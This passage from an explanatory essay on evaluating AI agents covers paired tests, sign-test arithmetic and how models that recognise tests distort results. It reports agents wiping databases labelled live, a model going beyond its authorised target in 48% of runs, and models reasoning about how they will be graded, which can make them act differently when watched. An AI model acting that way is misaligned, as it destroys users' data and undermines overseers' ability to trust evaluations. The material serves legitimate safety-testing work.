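z = 0.18 / √(0.21 × 0.79 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 3.1.

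Chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than 1 in 500 such tests. This approximation is poor for very small counts, where Fisher's exact test is better. OpenAI uses that test in the GPT-5.6 system card to compare rates of misbehaviour.

Agent B responds to the label, so it can't have merged the two states completely. It still wipes the "live" database in 12% of runs, perhaps because it sometimes puts finishing the job ahead of the label. A warning against wiping live data might help this agent, though it would do little for one that can't tell which data are live.

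Agent A shows no sign of using the label, but 100 runs can't rule out a modest effect, since the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −10 to +15 percentage points. Agent C clearly uses the label, though by the earlier rule for empty logs, its true rate of wiping "live" databases could be as high as 3%. Smaller tests are even less precise. In one of Wong and colleagues' door-opening tasks, Qwen3-VL 32B scored 0.80 with the history and 0.40 with a summary, but with ten runs of each, the difference was not significant.

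A hundred runs of one prompt are also evidence about only that prompt. To cover more ground, the tester could write 60 different tasks and run each once in both versions. Suppose, again with invented counts, that the agent wipes only the "test" database in 16 tasks and only the "live" one in 4, and does the same thing in both versions of the other 40. Only the 20 tasks with different outcomes help to answer the question. If the label didn't matter, each of these would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4, in either direction, is

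2 × (4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.012,

where the numbers in brackets count the ways to get 16, 17, 18, 19 or 20 heads in 20 tosses. The label therefore probably matters across these tasks, not just in one of them.

As in the altered games, the tester also needs a control change, such as a different server name. The tester can then move the important fact to see where it gets lost. If agent B responds to the label in the latest tool output but not when the label appeared 50 steps earlier, the tester can compare the two final prompts. If they are identical, the harness dropped the label. If the label is still there, the model failed to use it.

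The same method would help with the virtual machines. The tester would need three versions of the task, one in which the user authorises deleting machine 5, one in which the user doesn't mention it, and one in which the user prohibits it. An agent that deletes the machine equally often in the first two versions treats silence as permission.

### Models that recognise tests

The paired test assumes that the agent will treat a database labelled "live" in a test as it would treat a live database in real use. This assumption is becoming less reliable. If the agent can tell that it is in a test, its partition is finer than the tester assumed. That finer partition is also correct, since the label is false and no real data are at risk.

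OpenAI looks for a related behaviour that it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. It counts recognising a test as one form of this. For the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI had another model search Sol's written reasoning for metagaming. On a set of test tasks, Sol metagamed more than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, and slightly more at the same reasoning effort. Metagaming was especially common in some tests with impossible coding tasks.

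This can distort a behavioural test in either direction. An agent that expects to be graded may behave better than it would in real use. It may also be careless because it thinks it is in a toy environment, and wipe a test database when it would protect a real one. In the paired test, such an agent would look like agent A, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the agent can't distinguish live from test.

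A little arithmetic shows how much a clean result is worth. Let e be the share of runs in which the agent recognises the test. The rate of bad actions that the tester measures is

e × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − e) × (rate when it doesn't).

Suppose an agent makes no mistakes in 100 test runs. If it never recognises that it is being tested, its true error rate is probably below 3%. If it recognises half the runs as tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 50 are evidence about real use, and the limit rises to 6%. If it recognises all of them, the runs set no limit on its error rate in real use.

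OpenAI reports a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, 0%. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical essay, discusses what may be the same test or a related one. In the test it describes, the testers had hidden a tempting shortcut in the software around the task. Sol took the shortcut most of the time and Astra never did, but Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the runs.

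That reasoning doesn't prove that Astra behaved well because of the grader, since Astra might have left the shortcut alone anyway. But the reasoning does make the 0% result weaker evidence about real use. Less than a week after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its discussion of limitations, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

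One remedy is to build tests from real use. In what OpenAI calls deployment simulation, the tester takes recorded conversations with an older model and has the new model write the next turn. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* argues that this avoids most of the cues that reveal a test. Sol's rate of metagaming in these simulations was very low. However, if a model recognises a test but doesn't write that down, a search of its written reasoning can't detect it.

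Simulation is harder for agents because their actions change files and databases, and the tester can't repeat those changes on real systems. OpenAI uses another model to imitate the tools' replies. When OpenAI showed Sol a real and a simulated record side by side and asked which was real, Sol picked the simulated one 42% of the time. Sol would pick a perfect imitation 50% of the time, so some clues remain, though Sol was looking for them and had the real record for comparison.

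Replayed conversations also contain only situations that came up for users of earlier models. A tester who wants to see what an agent does when someone connects a live database in an unusual way may still have to invent the case, and the agent might recognise that it is invented.
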